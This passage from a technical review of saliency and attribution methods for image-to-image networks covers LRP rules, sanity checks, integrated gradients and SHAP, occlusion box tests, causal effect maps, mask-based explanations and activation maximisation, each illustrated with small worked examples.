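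One reason is that noisy maps can do well in the test. Researchers often use the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare the maps, and it is high when two images have matching local patterns. Two maps of random speckle have almost no matching patterns, so a method that ignored the network and produced pure noise would get an excellent result. Plain gradient maps are speckled, which may explain some of their success in the test.

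The other reason is that scrambling the late layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the early layers don't respond to a smooth lake, the later layers can't either, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank both before and after scrambling. Skip connections have a similar effect. Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of ResNet-34, a classifier whose skip connections carry features past each block of layers, and the class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because the network still behaved much as it had before.

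Binder and colleagues therefore recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check, not for ranking methods. Like Yona and Greenfeld, they accept its premise that a map doesn't explain a network's behaviour if it stays the same when that behaviour has clearly changed. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, since noise passes too. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents variants of gradient times input and LRP that remove much of the input's outline from the map when the network's weights are random. This makes the maps less misleading, but it doesn't show that they are correct for trained networks.

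### LRP rules that lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found that several LRP rules share guided backpropagation's insensitivity to the last layer, and for some of these rules they can prove why. The simplest case is the z⁺ rule, which is the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, the setting that ignores negative contributions. In the notation used earlier for ε-LRP, unit i receives this share of unit j's relevance:

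max(zⱼᵢ, 0) / Σₖ max(zⱼₖ, 0)

These shares are never negative, so each layer takes a kind of weighted average of the relevance it receives, and repeated averaging removes differences. Suppose that every layer has two units, and that each unit hands 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 30% to the other. The relevance of the left and right units then develops as follows:

| Layers passed | All relevance starts on the left | All relevance starts on the right |
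|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 |
| 10 | 0.50005, 0.49995 | 0.49995, 0.50005 |

After ten layers, the two maps are practically identical, although they are meant to explain different outputs. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which produces the same pattern for any input, up to a scaling factor. In their simulations, the product converges exponentially fast. A network's later layers can therefore affect the map less as the network gets deeper.

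Negative contributions can prevent this. If each unit in the example handed 120% of its relevance straight down and −20% across, the difference between the two columns would grow by a factor of 1.4 per layer. Sixt and colleagues' results for classifiers fit this explanation:

| Rule | Do the later layers still shape the map? |
|---|---|
| z⁺, or α = 1, β = 0 | Hardly |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Hardly |
| α = 5, β = 4 | Somewhat in VGG-16, less in ResNet-50 |
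| ε rule with ε = 0 | Yes |
| DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a baseline | Yes |

With α = 1 and β = 0, the VGG-16 map for "Persian cat" was almost identical to the map for "King Charles Spaniel" on the same picture. Convergence was nearly complete even in a classifier with six layers. The ε rule avoids this problem because it equals gradient times input in a network that uses only ReLU activations. Some researchers apply the ε = 0 rule to the last, fully connected layers and an αβ rule to the convolutions. The resulting maps change with the class, but Sixt and colleagues found that the last layers can only brighten or dim coarse regions, not select different details within them.

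*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more favourably, as displays of the input information that a network uses rather than as scores of influence. The maps may be useful for that purpose, but most people who make a heatmap want influence scores.

Sixt and colleagues did not test image-to-image networks, where the problem probably takes a different form. Most encoder-decoders have no fully connected layers, which speed up the convergence by mixing all positions at once. Relevance for one output pixel cannot leave that pixel's receptive field, so maps for two distant pixels will always differ in location. Maps for two classes at the same pixel are the most likely to become indistinguishable, because a U-Net computes every class score at a pixel from the same 64 numbers, and the relevance then passes back through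 the same convolutions.

The problem bears on GREMLIN, because Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn made its LRP maps with α = 1 and β = 0. They prefer LRP to the plain gradient map, which looked almost the same for every image they tried and indicated only that adding lightning would raise the radar estimate most. The LRP maps varied more, placing relevance near lightning if there was any and otherwise on dense cloud and cloud edges. GREMLIN has no classes for the maps to confuse, but they may still reflect which features the early layers respond to more than what the later layers do with those features. Relevance in the infrared channels also shifted towards lightning, so the maps are not simply outlines of the infrared images. But that shift could arise as early as the first convolution, where the channels mix.

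### What integrated gradients and SHAP cannot settle

Integrated gradients depends on all the layers, but its scores are easy to misread. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that users cannot reliably infer from integrated gradients or SHAP how the output would respond if a certain pixel changed by up to a given amount. SHAP is based on the method mentioned earlier that moves pixels from baseline to actual value in every possible order and averages the effects.

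The main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The method is complete. If it uses several baselines, the scores add up to the difference from their average output.
- The method is linear. If the network only adds up separate functions of the individual pixels, each pixel's score depends on its own function alone.
- The baseline value of the pixel can lie further than δ from its actual value.
- The network could be any member of a family rich enough to contain certain piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

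Under these assumptions, no rule for interpreting the score does better than guessing across the whole family of networks. If a rule detects a real effect with probability p, then for some network without the effect, it wrongly reports one with probability at least p.

A single pixel is enough to show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 1. With only one pixel, integrated gradients and SHAP both give it the output at 1 minus the output at 0:

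| Output as a function of the pixel | Score | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 1 | −1 |
| min(x, 1 − x) | 0 | −1 |

The first three functions have the same score, but slightly brightening the pixel raises the first function's output, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's. The function in the last row has a score of zero, although its output responds to the pixel. The score depends on the network's behaviour at a distant baseline, which may differ from its behaviour near the actual image.

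The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that most maps of trained networks are wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues tested how the methods do in practice, with ten networks for each of eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. On the three image datasets, all for classification, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did no better. But the image experiments varied single pixels, by up to 10% of their range, and one pixel rarely matters much to a classifier. Users mostly look at regions, for which the results might be better, although the theorem extends to groups of pixels.

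The proof should apply equally to an output pixel of an ordinary image-to-image network, because it doesn't require the output to be a class score. It should also apply to local attribution maps, which are complete and linear in the same sense, wherever the blurring changes a pixel by more than δ. The bias-free denoisers of Mohan and colleagues are an exception because they cannot compute functions like those in the last three rows of the table. For these denoisers, integrated gradients with a black baseline equals gradient times input, so a positive score on a pixel that is not black means that brightening it slightly would raise the output.

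The plain gradient is still reliable for small enough changes, as Bilodeau and colleagues prove, though how small depends on the network. For larger changes, the user can make the change and run the network again. Suppose the user wants to know whether a 5% change in one pixel can move the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the pixel. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, but varying ten pixels together requires roughly 20,000 trials.

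Testing every combination of pixels is impossible, so users have to decide which changes they care about. Image-to-image networks make this testing easier because each run shows how a change affects all the output pixels. Users who keep integrated gradients should at least report the baseline, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists among the unstated choices that commonly cause failures.

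### When the map resembles the picture

An image-to-image network's output usually has much the same outlines as its input, so a saliency map with those outlines seems to confirm that the network used the right edges. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that edges catch people's attention, so such maps will look right whether or not they reflect how the network works.

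Some methods add the input image's outlines to the saliency map through multiplication. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the image, and when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the result still looked like the image. The local attribution map has a version of this problem. It multiplies gradients by the changes between successive blurred versions of the image, and these changes add up to the sharp image minus the blurred one. Subtracting a blurred copy is a standard way to extract edges and texture, so the map would probably show both even if the gradients were random.

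The plain gradient can produce edges too, even though it has no such factor. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one convolution and one layer of ReLUs, then adds up the ReLU outputs. Its gradient is the same as a saliency map for the total output of a one-layer image-to-image network. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform area they are all on or all off, while near an edge the pattern differs.

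Suppose a network computes yᵢ = max(xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁, 0) and its input is 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5. Only the ReLU at the step is active, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 just before the step, +1 just after it and 0 everywhere else. A random kernel can mark the same step, so the edge in the saliency map is not evidence that the network has been trained.

Skip connections add to the problem. The uppermost one in a U-Net joins the first convolutions to the last ones at full resolution, so part of the gradient reaches the input without passing through the bottleneck. Scrambling the bottleneck leaves this route intact, and Binder and colleagues' results for ResNet-34 suggest that much of the map could survive. Some restoration networks also add the input image to the output, y = x + g(x). The derivative of each output pixel with respect to the input pixel at the same position then includes a 1 that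 scrambling cannot remove.

However, a map that looks like the input's edges may still be correct. A sharpening network has to use edges, and the filters in Mohan and colleagues' denoisers stop at them. But a method that copied edges from the input would produce the same resemblance, so the resemblance is poor evidence for either explanation. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn print an edge-detector image next to GREMLIN's LRP map to help readers see where the sharp gradients are. The similarity between the two images may mean that GREMLIN relies on cloud edges. They also tested this idea with artificial clouds, which is more direct evidence.

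A randomisation test could help distinguish between the two explanations, but a brief search found no published example on image-to-image networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests to object detectors, which return labelled boxes rather than images. The closest published evidence is Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn's comparison of GREMLIN before and after training, mentioned earlier. GREMLIN's SmoothGrad map changed, which shows that it depends on the weights, but its narrower spread doesn't show that the remaining detail comes from the training.

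The full test on a U-Net should start with the final layers, because every route to the output passes through them. The tester should also keep the signs of the scores, and check that the output has changed before expecting the map to change. Comparing maps for single output pixels is better than using a large target region, because each map is then confined to one receptive field and cannot trace the outlines of the whole picture. Even a map that passes is not tamper-proof, because saliency maps can be deliberately altered without changing the network's outputs.

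### Grad-CAM for image outputs

Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' test on classifiers, but Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn say that it requires at least one fully connected layer and so does not apply to typical image-to-image networks. The formula that Adebayo and colleagues give has no such requirement. Let S be the score to explain, and let Aₖ be the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM computes

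wₖ = the average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over all positions

map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Aₖ)

This requires only a convolutional layer and a number S that depends on it, so the user of an image-to-image network only needs to choose a suitable S.

Seg-Grad-CAM, an adaptation for segmentation networks, changes S to the sum of one class's scores over the pixels that the user selects. It keeps the rest of the formula, including the averaging, which discards the positions of the gradients. Suppose a feature map has two positions, both with the value 1, and the gradient of S is 1 at the first and 0 at the second. The average gradient is ½, so both positions score ½, although S doesn't depend on the second. The saliency map can therefore highlight areas outside the receptive field of S, which cannot affect S.

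Seg-XRes-CAM addresses this by pooling the gradients over small windows, then multiplying them by the feature maps position by position. With windows of a single cell, the two places in the example score 1 and 0. Larger windows bring the two scores closer together, and averaging the gradients over one window that covers the whole layer is the same as Seg-Grad-CAM.

Neither version can recover detail that the chosen layer lacks. At the bottleneck of a U-Net with four poolings, each cell corresponds to a block of 16×16 pixels, so a 256×256 image gives a map of 16×16 cells, which the software then enlarges. A map made at this layer also omits the fine detail that reaches the output through the skip connections.

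Choosing a later layer gives a sharper map, but in the extreme case the explanation is circular. If the chosen layer feeds directly into the final 1×1 convolution, the gradient of S with respect to each feature map, at every selected pixel, is that map's weight in the convolution. The averages wₖ are then proportional to those weights, and Seg-Grad-CAM's map is the network's image of class scores, apart from a constant, a scaling factor and the removal of negative values. It will look the same whichever pixels the user selects, and it will closely match the segmentation because both come from the same class scores.

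## What do box tests show that gradients do not?

A box test measures the effect of a large change to the input, which can be completely different from the effect of the very small change that a gradient measures. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), the second pixel has a gradient of 0, but a box test that sets it to 0 changes the output. A box test can therefore find pixels that affect the output without having any weight in the network's final sum. It also works on a network that the user can run but not inspect.

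### The procedure and its cost

Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, describes the original box test, which Zeiler and Fergus used on a classifier of photographs. They slid a small grey square across a picture and recorded how far the score of the correct class fell at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian, most positions made very little difference, but the score fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face.

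For an image-to-image network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a target region, run the network on the unaltered image and save the output.
2. Choose the width of the box, the stride (how far the box moves each time) and the fill value.
3. Place the box in one corner of the input, fill it and run the network again.
4. Compare the target region in the two outputs, and write the difference on the map at the position of the box.
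5. Move the box by one stride and repeat until the boxes have covered the image.

On an image N pixels wide, a box of width b with a stride of s takes ((N − b)/s + 1)² runs, plus one for the unaltered image. For a 256×256 image, that gives:

| Box width | Stride | Runs with a box |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 8 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 1 | 62,001 |

A plain gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass, so it needs far less computation than a box test for a single target region. But each run of a box test returns the whole output image, so the user can reuse the same runs for any other target. A backward pass gives a row of the Jacobian, while a run with a box gives something closer to a column. Making a separate map for each of 65,536 output pixels therefore takes 65,536 backward passes with gradients, but only 1,024 runs with box tests on an 8-pixel grid.

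Knowing the receptive field saves more runs when the target is small. If the target is a single output pixel with a receptive field of 17×17 pixels, that field overlaps only nine boxes on that grid, and the user can skip the rest.

A large box has a clear effect but locates it only roughly, and it makes the picture less like the training images. A small box may leave enough of the surroundings for the network to fill in what is missing. Boxes over the region whose output is being explained need separate treatment, because hiding the input there will usually have the largest effect but reveals little about how the network uses the surroundings.

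### Change in the output or change in the error

Step 4 can measure either how far the output moves or how much worse it gets. Suppose the true value of the target pixel is 10 and the network gives 12. Hiding patch A changes the output to 8, and hiding patch B changes it to 10:

| | Output | Change in output | Error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 12 | – | 2 | – |
| Patch A hidden | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
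| Patch B hidden | 10 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The output depends on both patches, but more on A. The error shows that patch B made the result less accurate, while A did not affect its accuracy. Measuring the output shows what the network relies on, but the error is needed to tell whether that reliance helps. Calculating the error requires the true image, which is available for test data but usually not in everyday use.

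If the target is a patch, averaging the absolute differences at its pixels is safer than comparing the two average values, because rises and falls can cancel. The error measure also affects the result. PSNR is logarithmic, so the same added error lowers it much more on an image that the network restores well. An extra 0.0001 of mean squared error lowers PSNR by 3 dB if the error was 0.0001, but by only 0.04 dB if it was 0.01.

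### The fill value

A box test compares the network's output on an image with its output on an altered copy, so the result depends on what the user puts in the box. Take a network that detects edges by computing y = x₂ − x₁, and a flat patch in which both pixels are 0.5. The output is 0 because there is no edge. If the user covers x₁ with a black box, the output becomes 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because the network detects the edge of the box, and x₁ looks important. If the user fills the box with the patch's mean, 0.5, the output stays 0 and the same pixel looks irrelevant.

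Gradient methods do not escape this choice. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out that gradient times input is a first-order approximation of what happens to the output when the input becomes zero, so the method has a black box built into it. In the example, it gives x₁ a score of 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, which is exactly the output with x₁ visible minus the output with x₁ black. For a box with any fill values bⱼ, the corresponding prediction is

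Σⱼ (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∂T/∂xⱼ, added up over the pixels in the box

A user can compare this number with the result of the box test. If the two agree for most boxes, the gradient would have been enough. Where they differ, the network's behaviour near the original image does not predict its response to the box.

Hu and colleagues, who developed causal effect maps, object to both of the usual fills, blurring and black. Blurring cannot test flat patches because it barely changes them. A black patch stands out sharply from its surroundings. They argue that a classifier can tolerate this because it responds to the overall content of a picture, but that restoration networks are sensitive to the brightness of individual pixels and may behave abnormally. In scientific data, the same fill can also mean different things in different channels. Zero is an ordinary value in GREMLIN's lightning channel, where it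 means no lightning, but in an infrared channel it could stand for a temperature that never occurs, depending on how the data are scaled.

No fill value is neutral. In the example, the mean-filled box correctly shows that x₁ adds nothing beyond what an average pixel would, and the black-filled box correctly shows that the output would change if x₁ were black. It is sensible to run the test with at least two fills and to be cautious about any patch that matters under only one.

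### Redundant evidence

Hiding one patch at a time misses evidence that the network can find in more than one place. Let y = min(1, x₁ + x₂), with both pixels equal to 1. The sum is 2, and the cap holds the output at 1. With a fill value of zero, the methods give:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Hiding one pixel | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |

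Hiding either pixel alone leaves a sum of 1, so the output stays at 1, but hiding both reduces the output to 0. The gradient is 0 for both pixels because of saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) notes that guided backpropagation does not solve this problem either. Integrated gradients does better than the box test here because it splits the output of 1 equally between the two pixels.

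Redundancy is probably common in the pictures used to test super-resolution. If a façade has a dozen similar windows, a network that uses all of them to restore one may restore it just as well when a box hides one of the others. Hiding pairs of patches would reveal some of these cases, but 1,024 patches give 523,776 pairs to test. Larger boxes help only if the redundant patches are next to each other.

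Random masks are a remedy that takes less computation. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) describes RISE, a method for classifiers. RISE hides random parts of the picture many times and averages the masks, weighting each by the score it produced. In the example, if each pixel is visible half the time, the average output is 1 when x₁ is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden. Both pixels then get some credit.

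### Four large boxes on a U-Net

A recent medical example shows how much these choices can matter. In *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data*, Alishiri and Arzani (2026) trained a U-Net on a simulation of blood flow in a brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The network takes a 36×36 map of blood speed in a slice through the aneurysm and outputs a 36×36 map of wall shear stress, the friction of the blood against the wall, in a region where this stress is high.

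Alishiri and Arzani divided the input into four quarters, set each quarter to zero in turn and measured the rise in mean squared error against the simulated stress. They also computed SHAP values for the quarters, which is practical because four quarters have only 16 combinations, and which can detect redundancy that zeroing one quarter at a time would miss. Both methods ranked the lower-right quarter as most important. So did a separate model they developed, which adds up integrals over parts of the input and so gives each quarter's exact contribution. But the quarter that this model ranked last came second in the other two rankings.

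Alishiri and Arzani regard the agreement about the lower-right quarter as cross-validation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Their SHAP values and box test use the same quarters, the same fill value of zero and the same kind of error. Their own model learned directly from the simulation, not from the U-Net, so its agreement may reflect blood flow rather than how the U-Net works.

The set-up also favours the lower-right quarter. Nearly nine-tenths of the region whose stress the U-Net predicts lies within that quarter's coordinates, so hiding it comes close to hiding the target itself. The fastest blood is mostly there too, and a fill of zero changes the input most where the blood is fastest, because Alishiri and Arzani scale the speeds in each input from 0 to 1. Repeating the test with each quarter's average flow as the fill would show how much of the result comes from the zero fill.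 Alishiri and Arzani warn that redundancy can make a region look less important than it is, and that masking can make it look more important by creating inputs unlike the training data.

Grad-CAM, with the sum of all output values as its target, provides a further comparison, but neither of its maps adds much support. The map from the first encoder stage follows steep changes in speed, many of them in the lower-right quarter, but early layers tend to respond to edges however later layers use them. The map from the deepest stage has only 2×2 cells.

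### Causal effect maps

Hu and colleagues avoid black and blurred boxes by filling the box with a piece of another photograph. They first give this piece the same degradation as the image, meaning the same loss of resolution, the same level of noise or the same kind of rain. The network then sees different content but the kind of damage it learned to repair. To make a causal effect map, they:

1. divide a 256×256 image into 1,024 patches of 8×8 pixels;
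2. run the network on the image and compute the PSNR of the target region;
3. replace one patch with a randomly chosen, degraded piece from DIV2K, a collection of photographs, and compute the PSNR again;
4. repeat this with other pieces and average the results;
5. do the same for every other patch outside the target region.

The effect of a patch p is

PSNR with the original patch − average PSNR with p replaced

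The effect is positive if the network restores the target better with the patch than it does, on average, with a random piece of a photograph in its place, and negative if it restores the target worse.

Stable averages require about 500 replacements per patch, or 512,000 runs per map. On one graphics card, that takes about ten hours for HAT, a large transformer. To reduce this, Hu and colleagues first make three replacements per patch and discard a patch as unrelated if none changes the PSNR by 0.01 dB. They then make 50 replacements for each remaining patch. This takes about 25,000 runs, or 4.9% of the full number. The resulting maps differ from the full ones by about 17% of the total absolute effect.

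Even when the replacement pieces come from real photographs, their source matters. When Hu and colleagues took them from a second photograph collection, the results hardly changed. For SwinIR, the share of helpful patches went from 22.9% to 23.2%. But when they took the pieces from the image under test, the maps became completely different. They conclude that such pieces are too limited and may bias the result. It seems equally possible that the two fills test different things. A piece of the same striped wall preserves the texture and changes only its exact position, whereas a piece of another photograph also removes the texture.

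Hu and colleagues ran the method on the 150 difficult images that Gu and Dong had selected. They enlarged the images fourfold after shrinking them, or removed heavy noise or artificial rain. Four network designs appear in all three tasks. The table gives the percentage of patches that helped, followed by the percentage that harmed:

| Network | Super-resolution | Denoising | Deraining |
|---|---|---|---|
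| X-Restormer | 38.3 / 27.9 | 7.9 / 4.2 | 29.6 / 22.4 |
| RCAN | 31.1 / 21.4 | 4.8 / 0.6 | 3.6 / 9.1 |
| SwinIR | 22.9 / 18.8 | 4.9 / 1.8 | 8.9 / 2.7 |
| SRResNet | 7.0 / 3.0 | 3.7 / 0.3 | 1.4 / 3.8 |

In super-resolution, the networks that use more patches also have more harmful ones. DRLN has more harmful patches (27.8%) than helpful ones (23.5%). In denoising, at least 88% of patches have no measurable effect in each of the nine networks that Hu and colleagues tested. In deraining, the share of patches used depends more on the network's design. X-Restormer uses about half the patches, while SRResNet uses about 5%, most of which are harmful.

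The harmful patches support Hu and colleagues' claim that using more of the input is not always better, but most of them are unlikely to be seriously misleading. A change of 0.01 dB, the threshold for keeping a patch, is a change of only about 0.2% in the mean squared error. Small effects can also have either sign by chance. If e is the network's error in the target region and d is the change in output when someone replaces a patch, the squared error goes from |e|² to

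|e|² + 2e·d + |d|²

When d is small, the middle term dominates, and if d is unrelated to e, that term is about as likely to be negative as positive. A network whose output shifted slightly and arbitrarily with distant content would therefore have roughly equal numbers of helpful and harmful patches, much like RNAN's 14.3% and 13.3%. The strongest effects are less balanced. For super-resolution with X-Restormer, they range on average from −0.21 to 1.22 dB.

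Some individual cases are much worse. On one image, the most harmful patch lowered PSNR by 4.98 dB for SAN and 3.43 dB for RCAN, but only 0.31 dB for SwinIR. Hu and colleagues then took a single pixel from RCAN's most harmful patch and adjusted its colour over 2,000 steps to bring the output closer to the true image. This raised the PSNR by 5.13 dB and corrected the texture. The result shows that RCAN is fragile, but not that the original pixel caused the error, because a search guided by the true image might have found a similar correction in a harmless patch. Hu and colleagues got better evidence by replacing RCAN's global pooling with pooling over smaller areas, which greatly reduced the worst harmful effect.

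They also trained SRResNet, RCAN and SwinIR on all three tasks together. In super-resolution, far fewer patches then had any effect, and quality fell more than in denoising or deraining. The architectures could still take in distant content, but the mixed training had led the networks to use mostly the area around the target.

The test by Hu and colleagues can't establish that adding mechanisms to take in the whole image is futile for denoising, as they suggest it may be. Every replacement patch has the same noise level as the original, so the test can't detect whether a network uses distant patches to estimate that level. The test also replaces only one patch at a time, so it could miss several hundred patches that each have an effect below 0.01 dB but matter together, as in the example with redundant pixels.

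### Do gradients show only correlation?

Hu and colleagues say that local attribution maps show only correlations, whereas their own maps show causes. They illustrate the difference with sales of T-shirts and ice cream, which rise together in summer although neither causes the other. To find out whether one affects the other, someone has to change the sales of one and see whether the other changes too.

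The comparison doesn't fit gradients. Summer weather raises both kinds of sales, but nothing plays that role when a user computes a derivative. A derivative is the effect of changing one pixel very slightly while holding all the others fixed, so it is as much an intervention as replacing a patch. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, likewise treat the gradient as a description of how the network responds to altered images close to the original. A local attribution map adds up many such effects. The two kinds of map differ in other ways:

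| | Local attribution map | Causal effect map |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The whole image, by small steps from blurred to sharp | One patch, all at once |
| What the user measures | Edge score of the target region | PSNR of the target region |
| What the sign means | Raises or lowers the edge score, though the pictures show absolute values | Helps or harms the restoration |
| Needs the true image | No | Yes |
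| Cost of one map | About 100 forward and backward passes | About 25,000 forward passes |

These differences can explain Hu and colleagues' example, in which a local attribution map for the network RNAN marks three patches, but replacing them has different effects on the PSNR. Two patches can both add edges to the target while one raises the error and the other lowers it.

Gradients can measure accuracy too if the true image is available. Let tᵢ be the true value of output pixel i, and let E be the sum of the squared errors (yᵢ − tᵢ)². Then

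∂E/∂xⱼ = 2 Σᵢ (yᵢ − tᵢ) × ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ

A positive value means that brightening pixel j slightly would make the restoration worse. If a local attribution map used the error instead of the edge score, its sign would therefore mean much the same as in a causal effect map. Comparing the two maps would then show how much it matters whether the input is altered through many small changes or one large one.

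Hu and colleagues also observe that their maps are highly similar in shape to local attribution maps, and count this in favour of their own method. That is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge that the older maps miss causes. In work on classifiers, Schinagl and colleagues make a more moderate case. They prefer methods that alter the input because these measure the response directly and can include interactions between pixels, while gradient methods need little computation but can favour edges and texture.

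### Keeping only a few pixels

The user can also reverse the box test by hiding nearly everything and looking for the smallest part of the image that preserves the output. This reveals redundancy that hiding single patches misses. In min(1, x₁ + x₂), either pixel alone is enough to give an output of 1, which is why hiding just one had no effect. However, the answer may not be unique. Keeping x₁ and keeping x₂ are equally good solutions, and a search that returns one of them does not reveal the other.

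Fong and colleagues developed a version for classifiers. For each of several areas, such as 5%, 10% or 20% of the picture, they search for the mask that gives the highest class score when everything outside it is blurred. They call the smallest mask that reaches a chosen score the extremal perturbation. They allow only smooth masks, because earlier work had found that an unrestricted search tends to produce strange patterns that trick the network. If the search finds the best mask for each area, then no mask of a smaller area that they tried would reach the chosen score.

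For a picture of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image alone scored higher than the whole image, and blurring the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. Removing the background may take away evidence for other classes, or it may create an unusual picture that the network happens to score highly. The mask that best preserves a high score therefore doesn't necessarily show which part of the image produced the original score.

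Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, who are not the team behind causal effect maps, applied the idea to image-to-image networks that estimate the distance of every point in a photograph. They claim that gradient methods cannot be used on such networks because the output is a map and not a score, but choosing a target region removes that obstacle. Their own method explains the whole depth map at once. It looks for a mask M, with values between 0 and 1, that minimises

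difference(N(I), N(I × M)) + λ × average of M

Here N is the depth network, I is the photograph, and λ sets the penalty for keeping a pixel. Searching for the mask directly gave noisy results, so they trained a second network to predict the mask from the photograph, leaving the depth network unchanged.

On indoor scenes, they then rounded the masks to 0 or 1 and measured the depth network's root-mean-square error against the true depth:

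| Pixels kept | Error | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.555 | – |
| 92.0% | 0.568 | 2% |
| 74.6% | 0.617 | 11% |
| 58.9% | 0.668 | 20% |
| 42.5% | 0.733 | 32% |
| 36.1% | 0.758 | 37% |
| 21.5% | 0.882 | 59% |

Hu, Zhang and Okatani conclude that the network can estimate depth from a sparse set of pixels with similar accuracy. "Similar" is generous for the setting they chose for their analysis, which keeps 36% of the pixels and raises the error by more than a third. Some of the increase may come from the masked images looking unfamiliar rather than from missing information, because the masked pixels are set to the average grey of the training photographs and the depth network had not trained on mostly grey pictures. Masking can't hide pixels that are already close to this grey, but they found that such pixels make up less than 2% of the pixels in the indoor images.

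The masks are more than edge maps. They often include the inside of small objects and leave out strong edges, such as those of shadows and white road markings. When Hu, Zhang and Okatani kept the pixels of an edge map instead, the depth estimates were less accurate. This comparison is stronger evidence than the look of a heatmap, although we should expect a mask trained to keep the estimates accurate to beat an edge detector.

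In outdoor scenes, the masks always highlighted the area around the vanishing point, where parallel lines such as the sides of the road appear to meet. This may have been because the error measure gave distant points more weight, so Hu, Zhang and Okatani repeated the test with two measures that depend on relative distance. The vanishing point remained prominent in the masks.

A trained mask may also add information. The mask network receives the whole photograph, so it could mark a table's outline by greying out the surroundings, and the depth network could then use that outline. Four different depth networks produced very similar masks, which Hu, Zhang and Okatani take as evidence that the method is stable. The masks may also be similar partly because the mask network had the same design each time. Increasing the mask network's encoder from 22 to 105 layers reduced the depth error from 0.740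 to 0.639 at the same λ. The larger network may have found better pixels, kept more of them, or drawn more useful outlines.

Hu, Zhang and Okatani also tried the opposite goal, training the mask network to find the few pixels whose removal damages the depth map most, but this produced no useful masks. A likely reason is that almost any strange pattern can disrupt a network's output, while a mask that keeps only a few pixels is much less likely to preserve the output by accident.

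## Can activation maximisation show what the network looks for?

Activation maximisation searches for an image that makes a chosen number in the network as large as possible. It usually starts from random noise, whereas saliency maps and box tests start from a particular image. Its users hope the resulting image shows what a unit or output responds to in general, not just in one photograph. The method dates from 2009, and many researchers call it feature visualisation.

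### The search

Let f(x) be the number to maximise when the input is x. The search, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, describe it for classifiers, goes as follows:

1. Keep the network's weights fixed and start with an image x of random noise.
2. Run the network and compute f(x).
3. Pass the gradient back to the input, which gives ∂f/∂x for every pixel.
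4. Take a small step in that direction: x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where η is the step size.
5. Apply any constraints on the image and repeat from step 2. Zhu and Cangelosi take 1,000 steps.

Step 3 computes the plain gradient map of an artificial image that changes at each iteration. The search therefore has the same limitations as the gradient. For example, if the starting noise leaves a unit's ReLU switched off, the gradient is zero and the search cannot begin.

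The search also finds only a local maximum, and the image it finds can depend on the starting point. For the earlier function min(1, x₁ + x₂), a search that starts at (0.1, 0.6) and takes equal steps in both pixels stops at (0.25, 0.75), where the output reaches 1. Starting from (0.6, 0.1), it stops at (0.75, 0.25). The right-hand pixel is brighter in the first image and the left-hand pixel is brighter in the second, although the function treats the two pixels alike.

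### What a constraint adds to the picture

Consider the filter (−1, 2, −1), which responds to a pixel that is brighter than its two neighbours:

f = −x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃

The gradient is (−1, 2, −1) whatever the input, so the search adds the same pattern at every step and f grows forever. There is no best input until the user sets a limit, and the answer depends on the limit:

| Limit | Best input | Value of f |
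|---|---|---|
| The squares of the pixel values add up to 1 (unit norm) | (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41) | 2.45 |
| Every pixel lies between 0 and 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |

The first answer is the filter itself divided by its length, √6. It shows that the centre has twice the weight of each neighbour, but it uses negative brightness, which no photograph contains. The second answer is a possible photograph, but it shows only the sign of each weight, so the filter (−5, 2, −0.1) would give the same picture.

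A smoothness penalty can remove the pattern. The usual penalty is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, which the user multiplies by λ and subtracts from f. With pixels between 0 and 1, the best input for the filter is still (0, 1, 0) if λ is below 1, but a uniform grey if λ is above 1. A blank result can therefore mean that the penalty was too strong.

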